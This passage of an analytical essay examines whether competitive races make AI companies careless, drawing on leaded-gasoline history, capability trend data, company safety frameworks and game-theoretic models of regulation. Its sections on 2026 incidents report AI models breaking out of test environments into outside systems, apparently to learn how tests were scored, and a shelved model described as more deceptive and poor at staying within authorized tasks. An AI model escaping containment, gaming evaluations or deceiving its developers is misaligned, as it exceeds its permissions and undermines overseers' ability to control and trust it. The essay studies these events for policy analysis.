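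The conference asked for an expert committee. In January 1926, after only months of study, the committee reported no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, and sales resumed. According to Kovarik's *Ethyl lead gas history*, the industry then financed scientists willing to support it, and they became the guardians of the standards for judging lead's effects on health. Executives falsely claimed that there was no alternative. For about fifty years, no challenge from scientists, courts or regulators had an effect. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the law the first of its kind, although the paper had covered city and state bans in the 1920s.

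The American phase-out began with a different problem, which was that lead stops catalytic converters from working. General Motors had agreed to fit these devices, which clean the exhaust, to new cars after Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency announced a phase-out in 1972. Ethyl immediately sued, according to HuffPost, and a federal appeals court upheld the agency's standards in 1976. The United States banned lead in fuel for road vehicles in 1996, 72 years after the deaths at Bayway. Britain ended general sales in 2000, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021.

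The lag was much shorter for harm to workers than for harm to the public. Everyone could see what had killed the men at Bayway, and a ban followed within weeks. Harm to the public was real but slow and invisible, so progress toward a rule stalled at the second step, and the companies paid for much of the research that might have restarted it. Some of the uncertainty was genuine, since nobody in 1925 knew how little lead could damage a child. But Henderson knew enough to recommend caution before the fuel was entrenched, which supports the objection to Collingridge.

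A close race played little part in the delay in regulating leaded gasoline. Ethyl was the only American seller of the lead additive for more than two decades, so it was not cutting corners to stay ahead of a rival. Profit, influence over research and a hidden harm were enough to delay rules for half a century. The delay began to end when the country's largest carmaker needed unleaded fuel for its own cars and no longer had a reason to defend leaded gasoline. A long delay is therefore not proof of a race, and a rule that ended the race in AI could still leave companies disputing the evidence about their products.

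### AI's pace and a law's timetable

AI may change a great deal during a lag much shorter than this one. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

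Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would take effect only after 18 months. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this delay the bill's biggest problem. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times in those 18 months and become 32 times as long. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work.

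The result depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) reported a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The table compares the recent pace with the slow end of that range, seven months. In the last row, the law takes a year to pass and 18 months to take effect.

| Time until the rules apply | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
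|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| 30 months | about 320-fold | about 20-fold |

These figures don't measure danger. A model might handle much longer software tasks and be no more dangerous, or a small improvement might be just enough to make a serious attack possible. A doubled horizon doesn't mean twice as much automation, either. METR points out that a more capable AI may need help less often but fail in more complicated ways, so people take longer to fix each failure. Some work also requires a success rate of at least 98 percent, while the headline horizons are based on a 50 percent success rate.

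Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add very different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

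The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Over 18 months, even a 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the growth anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold.

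Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more basic challenge. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies, he calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes of real work, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

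The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam's 26.7-hour figure was converted from a general index of AI ability, not measured by METR. Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that models do worse on messy ones. The 32-fold figure is a reasonable projection for well-defined software tasks if the recent pace continues, but it probably overstates how much more useful AI will be in an ordinary office.

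How much the delay weakens a law also depends on what the law requires. A rule that names particular tests may be out of date on the day it takes effect, but a duty to report accidents works equally well for weak and strong models.

### Acting without a new law

Some rules need no new legislation. Courts can apply the general duty of reasonable care to products that didn't exist when judges developed it, and agencies can use powers they already have, as New York's health board did in 1924. A new law can also take effect in stages. Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

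Using existing law avoids the wait for new legislation, but not the earlier steps. A court still needs proof of harm and its cause before awarding damages, and people who breathed exhaust fumes could not have provided that proof for decades. Officials can order a halt before the harm occurs, but only if they recognize the danger and are willing to act. The bans of the 1920s also show how easily officials can drop a quick response once the companies produce a favorable study.

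Opponents of early rules worry about fixing a rule in place before anyone understands the technology. The committee of 1926 made this mistake, though it erred toward leniency. It judged a slow poison on a few months' evidence, and its verdict outlasted its request for more research. Rules for AI could go wrong in a similar way if they relied on today's measurements. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. By November it was using harder tasks and reporting horizons of up to 27 hours. A law passed that spring with a 20-hour limit would have relied on a test that could not reliably identify the models over the limit.

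Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions helps with both worries. Officials can lift a temporary halt if it turns out to be unnecessary, and an agency can replace an outdated test faster than a legislature can amend a law. But nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it for anyone to download. Halts also delay any benefits of the technology, and a long one may break up a research team that would be hard to reassemble.

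## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

While lawmakers catch up, AI companies work mostly under safety rules they wrote themselves. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence on whether racing makes them careless, but it is hard to interpret. Much of the information comes from unnamed employees or from the companies. A company that skips a safety test may be trying to beat a competitor, but it may also have made a mistake, wanted to save money, or not known how to test for the danger. Rivalry is the cause only if the company would have taken more care without a competitor close behind, and nobody can observe what it would have done in that case.

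### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). Criddle reported that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, a more capable model. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Criddle's sources blamed the pressure to keep up with competitors. The Decoder also mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

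A shorter test is not always worse, since a small update to a model that people have already examined may need only a few days of testing. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), from the same month, says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It says OpenAI has built automated tests to keep up and still has experts examine some dangers in depth. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of the problems nobody had expected.

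Companies have also released models without the expected safety reports. On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a report because it was not a frontier model (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The next day, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings with every frontier release. OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models, so it could keep this promise and still publish no safety findings for a model that many people use.

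Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, some weeks before publishing a safety report on it. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), the company considered the release experimental and said it had already tested the model for safety.

Rivalry is a plausible reason for a company to release a model before its safety report is ready. But safety reports take work and bring in little money, so a company without rivals might neglect them too. A missing report doesn't mean a company skipped the tests. The greater harm may be to trust between companies, because without these reports they have less of the evidence about each other that firms in an assurance game need.

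### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that sets out how the company will test for severe dangers and which safeguards it will require. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for a model with "Critical" capability. A group of internal safety leaders advises the company's leadership, which can reject the advice.

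The 2025 update also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which is easy to read as permission to join a race to the bottom.

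The clause is a promise not to lower safeguards until a rival does. It stops a company from starting a decline, but it also lets the least careful company's safeguards determine how far the others can lower theirs. Suppose three companies all have safeguards at level 10, and each has made this promise. If they all keep their word, the safeguards stay at 10. If a fourth company without such a promise releases a comparable system with safeguards at level 4, the other three can drop to 5.

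When a company loosens its safeguards because a rival has, the added risk depends on the type of danger. A second unsafe model may make little difference if the first already gives criminals everything they need. But if each model might escape control by itself, every additional unsafe model adds to the danger, as every company does in Gan's model of the race. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out loosening safeguards in the second case, though OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

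This clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for complying with new laws in California and Europe, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from the first version of its framework, published in 2023. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science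 officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

People dispute how firm the old pledge was. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic had promised delays "if needed", with no stated exception for a rival that kept going. But a footnote in the October 2024 version of the policy did contain an exception. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the total risk would be small. In that case, it promised to admit how dangerous the situation was and to press the American government for regulation.

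Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the new policy still commits Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models if somebody else has released one first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth since February 2026, and it keeps an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

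Google DeepMind took a similar position in the second version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in February 2025. The company described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

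Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a company naming competition as a reason for weakening a safety promise. Competition could still be partly an excuse, since blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that the promise was too expensive to keep. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that stem from immature science and cost and have little to do with rivals. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the security it would need at the highest levels was probably beyond what any company could achieve alone.

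Anthropic's future behavior could help show which of these reasons mattered most. If competition was the main reason, the company should be willing to restore the pledge once its rivals make the same promise. That promise would not be enough if the main problem was the tests.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to share. In September, The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.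 According to the employees, the company added no safeguards.

The emails are good evidence of haste, but they don't show why the release date mattered so much. A company may set a date to beat a rival, to please investors or to stop a project from dragging on. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company took every safety concern seriously but recognized that it had to improve its safety work faster.

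Other employees did blame competition. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said staff had complained to the company's leaders and board, and that some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security program was working.

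These complaints concerned a different danger, that spies or thieves might steal OpenAI's technology. They also began when the commercial race was much less intense, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. For example, OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects. (The company says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere.) A small laboratory might choose this arrangement for convenience and never get around to changing it. Competition may then have made the change harder to justify, but it can't be the only reason for a habit that began before the race.

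One of Reuters' sources said that in August, after the break-in, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. The company therefore already had people who could do this work but had assigned them to other things. Competitive pressure had not eased since June. The main change was that everyone now knew what could go wrong, which suggests that executives had underestimated the danger. Competition could still have been a cause, because people in a hurry may be slow to take a warning seriously.

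The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This dispute provides little evidence either way about the effects of competitive pressure.

### Similar incidents at other companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their models had left test environments and entered outside systems without permission. This could have happened because a shared race made all of them careless, or because nobody yet knew how to contain such models or train them not to break out.

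METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI had not asked for the attack and would have had no commercial reason to want it. If developers can't reliably train a model to stay within its task, a slower schedule would prevent such incidents only if the company used the extra time to improve training or containment.

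Anthropic's incidents had a simpler immediate cause. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real. A company with no competitors could have made the same mistake, though it is unclear whether it would have noticed sooner.

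Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames poor security and careless training at OpenAI, Yang reports. He thinks the other AI companies are not much better. OpenAI had the most cases of worrying behavior and, according to experts in the same report, some of the most troubling. The race alone cannot explain this difference, because Anthropic and Google were in it too. The difference could come from management, the number of tests each company ran, or how much each chose to disclose.

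### Models that companies held back

OpenAI delayed its best models at least twice in 2026, so competition does not always override caution. In August, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's definition of "critical" includes devising and carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI's own rule therefore seems to have changed what it did, even though it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive.

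Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for tighter safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

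According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. If that applied to everything OpenAI ran, the same computers would do only 83 percent as much other work. For a company whose computing power doubles every six months, the rate Gan assumed, this would mean falling about seven weeks behind. That delay is small for a company that is a year ahead but serious in a close race, so the burden of a precaution is hard to separate from the effect of rivalry.

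In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

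OpenAI's decision to stop a release is the best single piece of evidence against the strong form of the claim, that a company in a race has no choice but to release. OpenAI had a finished model, a release date and close competitors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions."

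Still, OpenAI had selfish reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident so soon after Hugging Face could have been disastrous for the company. In terms of the two-firm example, the payoff for being the only fast firm may have dropped from 5 to below 3. Shelving a faulty product is also easier when a replacement is nearly ready. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

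OpenAI may also have expected its competitors to go slower. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for an industry slowdown two weeks before. Both companies signed a White House accord on self-policing the day after the news about GPT-6.1 broke. A firm with that expectation would slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though a speech is much weaker evidence than seeing a rival stop.

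Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on November 30 OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), from ai-today.org, OpenAI's reasoning is that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. This fits the claim about races well. But OpenAI has an interest in saying its pause hurt it while it asks competitors to accept the same limits, and it has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

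These delays show that companies can resist competitive pressure, but they are poor evidence of how often companies give in to it. A shelved model makes headlines, but if a company releases a model without repeating a test it should have repeated, the public may never find out unless an employee talks. OpenAI also introduced its strictest precautions only after an incident had made the danger obvious, so its behavior in August and September may be a poor guide to how it would treat a danger that nobody has seen yet.

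### What 272 experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, spreading 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

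"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval, 12.0 to 21.6) of a catastrophe from competition within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 7 percent chance with practical, cost-effective precautions.

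That is a drop of more than half. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell from about 21 percent to 12, a little under half, so the experts may think competition is easier to fix than the other two. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences. They deliberately described the precautions briefly, so each expert may have imagined different measures, and they did not ask the experts which ones would work.

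These figures are judgments and cannot confirm that competition causes harm. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate the risk of a race that increases the chance that developers release unsafe systems, so anyone rating its severity had to accept, or at least imagine, that races have this effect. The experts who volunteered may also worry more about AI than others do, and in earlier research specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. The study is better evidence that people who work on AI risk take the race seriously than it is of how dangerous the race is. The experts did answer before the incidents of 2026, so their ratings were not a reaction to them.

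### Telling rivalry from other causes

Better evidence would come from comparing many releases. For each model, a researcher would need to know how long the company tested it, which problems were still open at release, and how close competitors were to releasing something similar. The possible causes predict different patterns:

| Main cause | When testing would be shortest | What longer tests would find |
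|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | When a competitor is about to release | Faults that the short tests missed |
| Cost | Whenever testing is expensive, with or without a close competitor | Faults that the short tests missed |
| Error | At no particular time in relation to competitors | Some faults, if somebody checks the setup again |
| Immature science | At no particular time in relation to competitors | Few additional faults, until the tests improve |

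The last column is the easiest to check, because outside evaluators could spend six months testing a model that a company tested for a week. If they found serious faults that the company could have found with more time, then haste made its testing worse. Evaluators would also need the release dates, because the test results would not show why the company hurried.

Even then, companies may hurry most with their most capable models, which are also the hardest to test. Hill and Stein faced the same problem with important proteins, and dealt with it partly by studying laboratories that cared less about being first. The closest equivalent in AI might be a government or university laboratory that builds and tests its own models, but none works at the frontier with comparable resources. A more practical comparison would be a company's less contested products, such as a specialized model that no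 rival is building.

Internal documents could settle individual cases faster than statistics. An email moving a release forward because Google had announced a date would be strong evidence of rivalry, and so would a budget that cut testing in the same week. If the release date had been set a year earlier and nobody mentioned competitors, error or cost would be a more likely explanation. The emails about monitoring at OpenAI fall between these cases because the executives mentioned a deadline in their reply but not the reason for it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may reveal more of the correspondence.

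## How to tell whether something levels a race

A remedy for a harmful race can level the contest between rivals, so that a careful company doesn't lose to a hasty one. It can also level a technology with its institutions, so that safety research, tests and laws keep up with what the technology can do. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that scholars of regulation have long called institutions' failure to keep up the "pacing problem". Amodei (2026) seeks the second kind of leveling in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he asks companies to slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up."

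A measure can improve safeguards without leveling the race, or do the reverse. If a foundation pays for safety research and gives everyone the results, safeguards improve, but a company that slows down alone still loses customers to its rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms. If a rule instead held every company to the same speed but set that speed too high, nobody would gain by rushing, but the technology would still advance faster than its safeguards. When Gan's common rule can delay arrival by no more than a year, it ends the contest but leaves a 47 percent risk of catastrophe.

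### How large a penalty has to be

In the two-firm example, a firm gains 2 from being fast if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival is fast, so an expected penalty above 2 for being fast makes being careful the better choice in both cases.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must exceed 8, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. But a firm can't pay more than it has. If bankruptcy limits its loss to 6, inspectors have to catch more than a third of violations, however large the fine.

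A penalty that is nearly large enough can leave one firm going fast and the other being careful, with the careful one far behind. This is the likely outcome when the expected penalty is 1.5. A firm that goes fast alone still gets 3.5, more than the 3 from joint care. But if both firms go fast, each gets −0.5, so a firm that expects its rival to go fast does better by being careful and getting 0.

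Losing a rival's cooperation can also serve as a penalty for cheating. Suppose a firm gets 3 if both firms are careful, 5 if it secretly speeds up and nobody notices, and 1 if its rival notices and starts to race. Cheating is then worse on average than being careful if the chance of detection is above one half. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, a race is worth 1, and an undetected advance is worth 3.2. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating worse on average than cooperating. But a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time, so the threat of losing cooperation is a poor safeguard if one undetected advance could be disastrous.

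A penalty also has to apply to both firms. If a law binds only Firm A, A is careful and gets 0 while B is fast and gets 5. A does worse than it would in the race, and the public still faces the consequences of B's haste.

### Six questions

The arithmetic suggests six questions to ask about a proposed leveling factor:

1. Does it change the payoff, by making haste less rewarding or care more so?
2. Does it cover every competitor that matters, meaning any whose haste could win the prize or cause the harm?
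3. Does it make compliance visible, so that others can tell a careful company from a hasty one?
4. Does it act in time, before the companies have made the choices it is meant to influence?
5. Does it stay independent of those it binds?
6. Does it cost less than it saves?

A measure that fails one question may still do some good. Gan's model of three racing AI companies gives a rough idea of how much good a measure can do if it fails one of the first two questions.

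| Policy | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace | 0.06% at that company, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Every company spends 25% on safety, with speed left free | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule on speed, 5% spent on safety | 0.06% | 6% |
| Common rule on speed, 25% spent on safety | Set by the rule | 4.1% |

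### When only one company slows down

Restraint by one company reduces risk 27 percent as much as the same restraint applied to all three. Most of that reduction comes from the company no longer adding much danger. Under Gan's formula for total risk, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 61 percent even if the rivals carried on as before. Their partial slowdown lowers it by another 4 points.

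As a result, the careful company reaches the end of the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. Under Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. Under the common rule, every company's payoff more than triples. The companies would therefore welcome a rule that bound them all, but none has a reason to go first.

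Covering every company in one country may not be enough either. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country whose foreign rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk and a requirement to use only older models for AI research both lower the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world. Both rules slow the leader mainly toward the end of the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up and have a very capable AI too.

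### When safety improves but speed still pays

Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety covers all the competitors, but it barely changes what they gain from speed. The prize is still as large, and the extra safety work makes each month of haste less dangerous, so the companies put all their remaining computing power into research. The rule doesn't level the race, but it is worth having because it helps safeguards catch up. Risk falls by about 21 points, more than it does when one company almost stops.

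The model probably exaggerates how much the companies would speed up. In the model, they earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by abandoning them altogether, whereas a real company would need the revenue.

The AI Futures Project proposes closing this escape route by requiring companies to spend, for example, 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 70 percent on serving outside customers, which leaves 5 percent for making AI more capable. In Gan's model, limiting every company to 5 percent capability research lowers the risk to 40 percent, even with safety work at its original level. More safety work should lower it further. But the AI Futures Project warns that some safety research also makes AI more capable, and assumes in its projections that this would have the same effect as spending another 5 percent on capability research. With 10 percent spent on capability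 research, the risk in Gan's model is 52 percent.

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles a safety requirement more than a limit on speed. Six AI and chip companies agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast each company moves, so Gan concludes that it could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

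### Seeing compliance and responding to it

A safety research requirement works only if somebody can tell what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult, because companies know more than regulators do and most research will probably serve both safety and product development. It therefore suggests making companies publish the code and results of their required safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used computing power meant for safety work to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mostly have to check that the work was public, which is easier than judging its purpose. But companies may keep their best methods out of research they have to publish, which could make that research less useful.

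Emery-Xu and colleagues found that countries may cut safety drastically when they learn they are close together in a race. An inspector avoids much of that danger by reporting only whether a company kept to its limits, not how capable its models are.

Detection also has to lead to a response that deters violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection. It leaves open what response would follow and what it would need to deter anyone. In the two-firm example, a system that only detects violations would provide the one-in-four chance of being caught but not the penalty of 8.

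### Timing, independence and cost

A company deciding whether to rush will give less weight to a rule that may arrive too late. Suppose it sees an even chance that the rule will be in force before it launches, and that inspectors would then catch one violation in four. The chance of a penalty is one in eight, so the penalty must exceed 16 to deter it from rushing.

The rules that are quickest to set up tend to be crude. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already order a temporary pause with little preparation. It considers a limit on each company's overall risk the best system, but that would need skilled outside assessors and much more time to set up. Starting with a pause and replacing it with a risk limit later is a sensible compromise, provided the replacement happens.

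The more a rule depends on judgment, the more it matters that the people applying it are independent. AI companies would press risk assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use the same assessments to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power that applies to everyone is harder for either to misuse. But it treats dangerous and harmless projects alike, so a rule that targets the dangerous ones may be worth some risk to independence.

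Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the related problem of who writes the rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company could benefit from a rule that kept every competitor in its current position. This is a good reason to check a proposal's terms, though a rule that suits its author may still be a good one. On the same problem, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* recommends that no single laboratory, company or interest group decide the pace of AI.

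In the two-firm example, each firm gains 2 when both are careful instead of hasty. If inspections cost each firm more than 2, both would rather race than agree to them. Gan's agreement between countries has the same limit. With his numbers, doubling the cost of monitoring makes the agreement impossible from the start. A government can still impose rules that cost companies more than they gain, and should do so if the public saves enough. It also has to count what customers lose when useful products arrive later.

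### Publishing every finding

Complete openness would level the rivals without limiting anyone's speed. If every company immediately published each discovery about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, so rushing would no longer improve a company's chance of winning the prize. Each company's research would also advance every other company's AI, so the company would have to count all the danger its work added. Without these two reasons to rush, the companies in Gan's model slow to the pace of the common rule.

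Gan argues that real releases fall short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals can read what they publish. Even a short delay preserves part of the contest. By his numbers, a company that withheld its findings long enough to gain a six-month lead over two otherwise equal rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent.

Publication also creates a risk that criminals will misuse the methods. The model leaves this risk out because Gan interprets the catastrophe as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend. If a technology is easy to turn into a weapon, complete openness could end the race and still make the public less safe.

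### Reducing the number of competitors

Merging the two firms in the example would solve their dilemma. A single owner would get the sum of both payoffs, which is 6 if it takes care with both products, 5 if it rushes one and 2 if it rushes both. In Gan's model, a company with no rivals would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, because it would have neither reason to rush.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources to work on both safety and new capabilities. The researchers also see merit in a cautious public project, which would add a competitor but would put safety first and encourage private companies to be more careful.

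A single owner still has no reason to consider harm to outsiders. Ethyl's long American monopoly on its lead additive did not protect the people who breathed the exhaust. A government that announced it would license only one or two AI companies might also start a fierce race for the licenses. Domestic mergers do not remove foreign competitors.

Consolidation also concentrates power. The surviving company could charge what it liked and decide who may use the technology, and a government that depended on the company would find it hard to punish it. If the company claimed that some precaution was impossible, regulators could no longer point to a competitor that had taken it. Putting the work under government control moves this power without dispersing it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, warns that a single government project could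 harm national security more than the status quo if its design or management were not cautious and secure enough.

Three separate companies under a common rule move at the same pace as a monopolist in Gan's model, and customers can still choose their supplier. The case for merging the companies therefore rests mainly on such a rule being too hard to enforce. Fewer companies are easier to inspect, which favors some consolidation. But a government too weak to hold three companies to a speed limit would probably also struggle to control one very powerful company.

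## Laws and inspection

The US Congress first regulated an industry for safety when it passed a weak steamboat law in 1838. It passed a much stronger one in 1852. Because both laws dealt with the same danger, comparing them shows what inspection can add to a rule. AI laws now differ in a similar way. Most require companies to disclose what they do, and a few let officials stop them.

### Steamboat boilers

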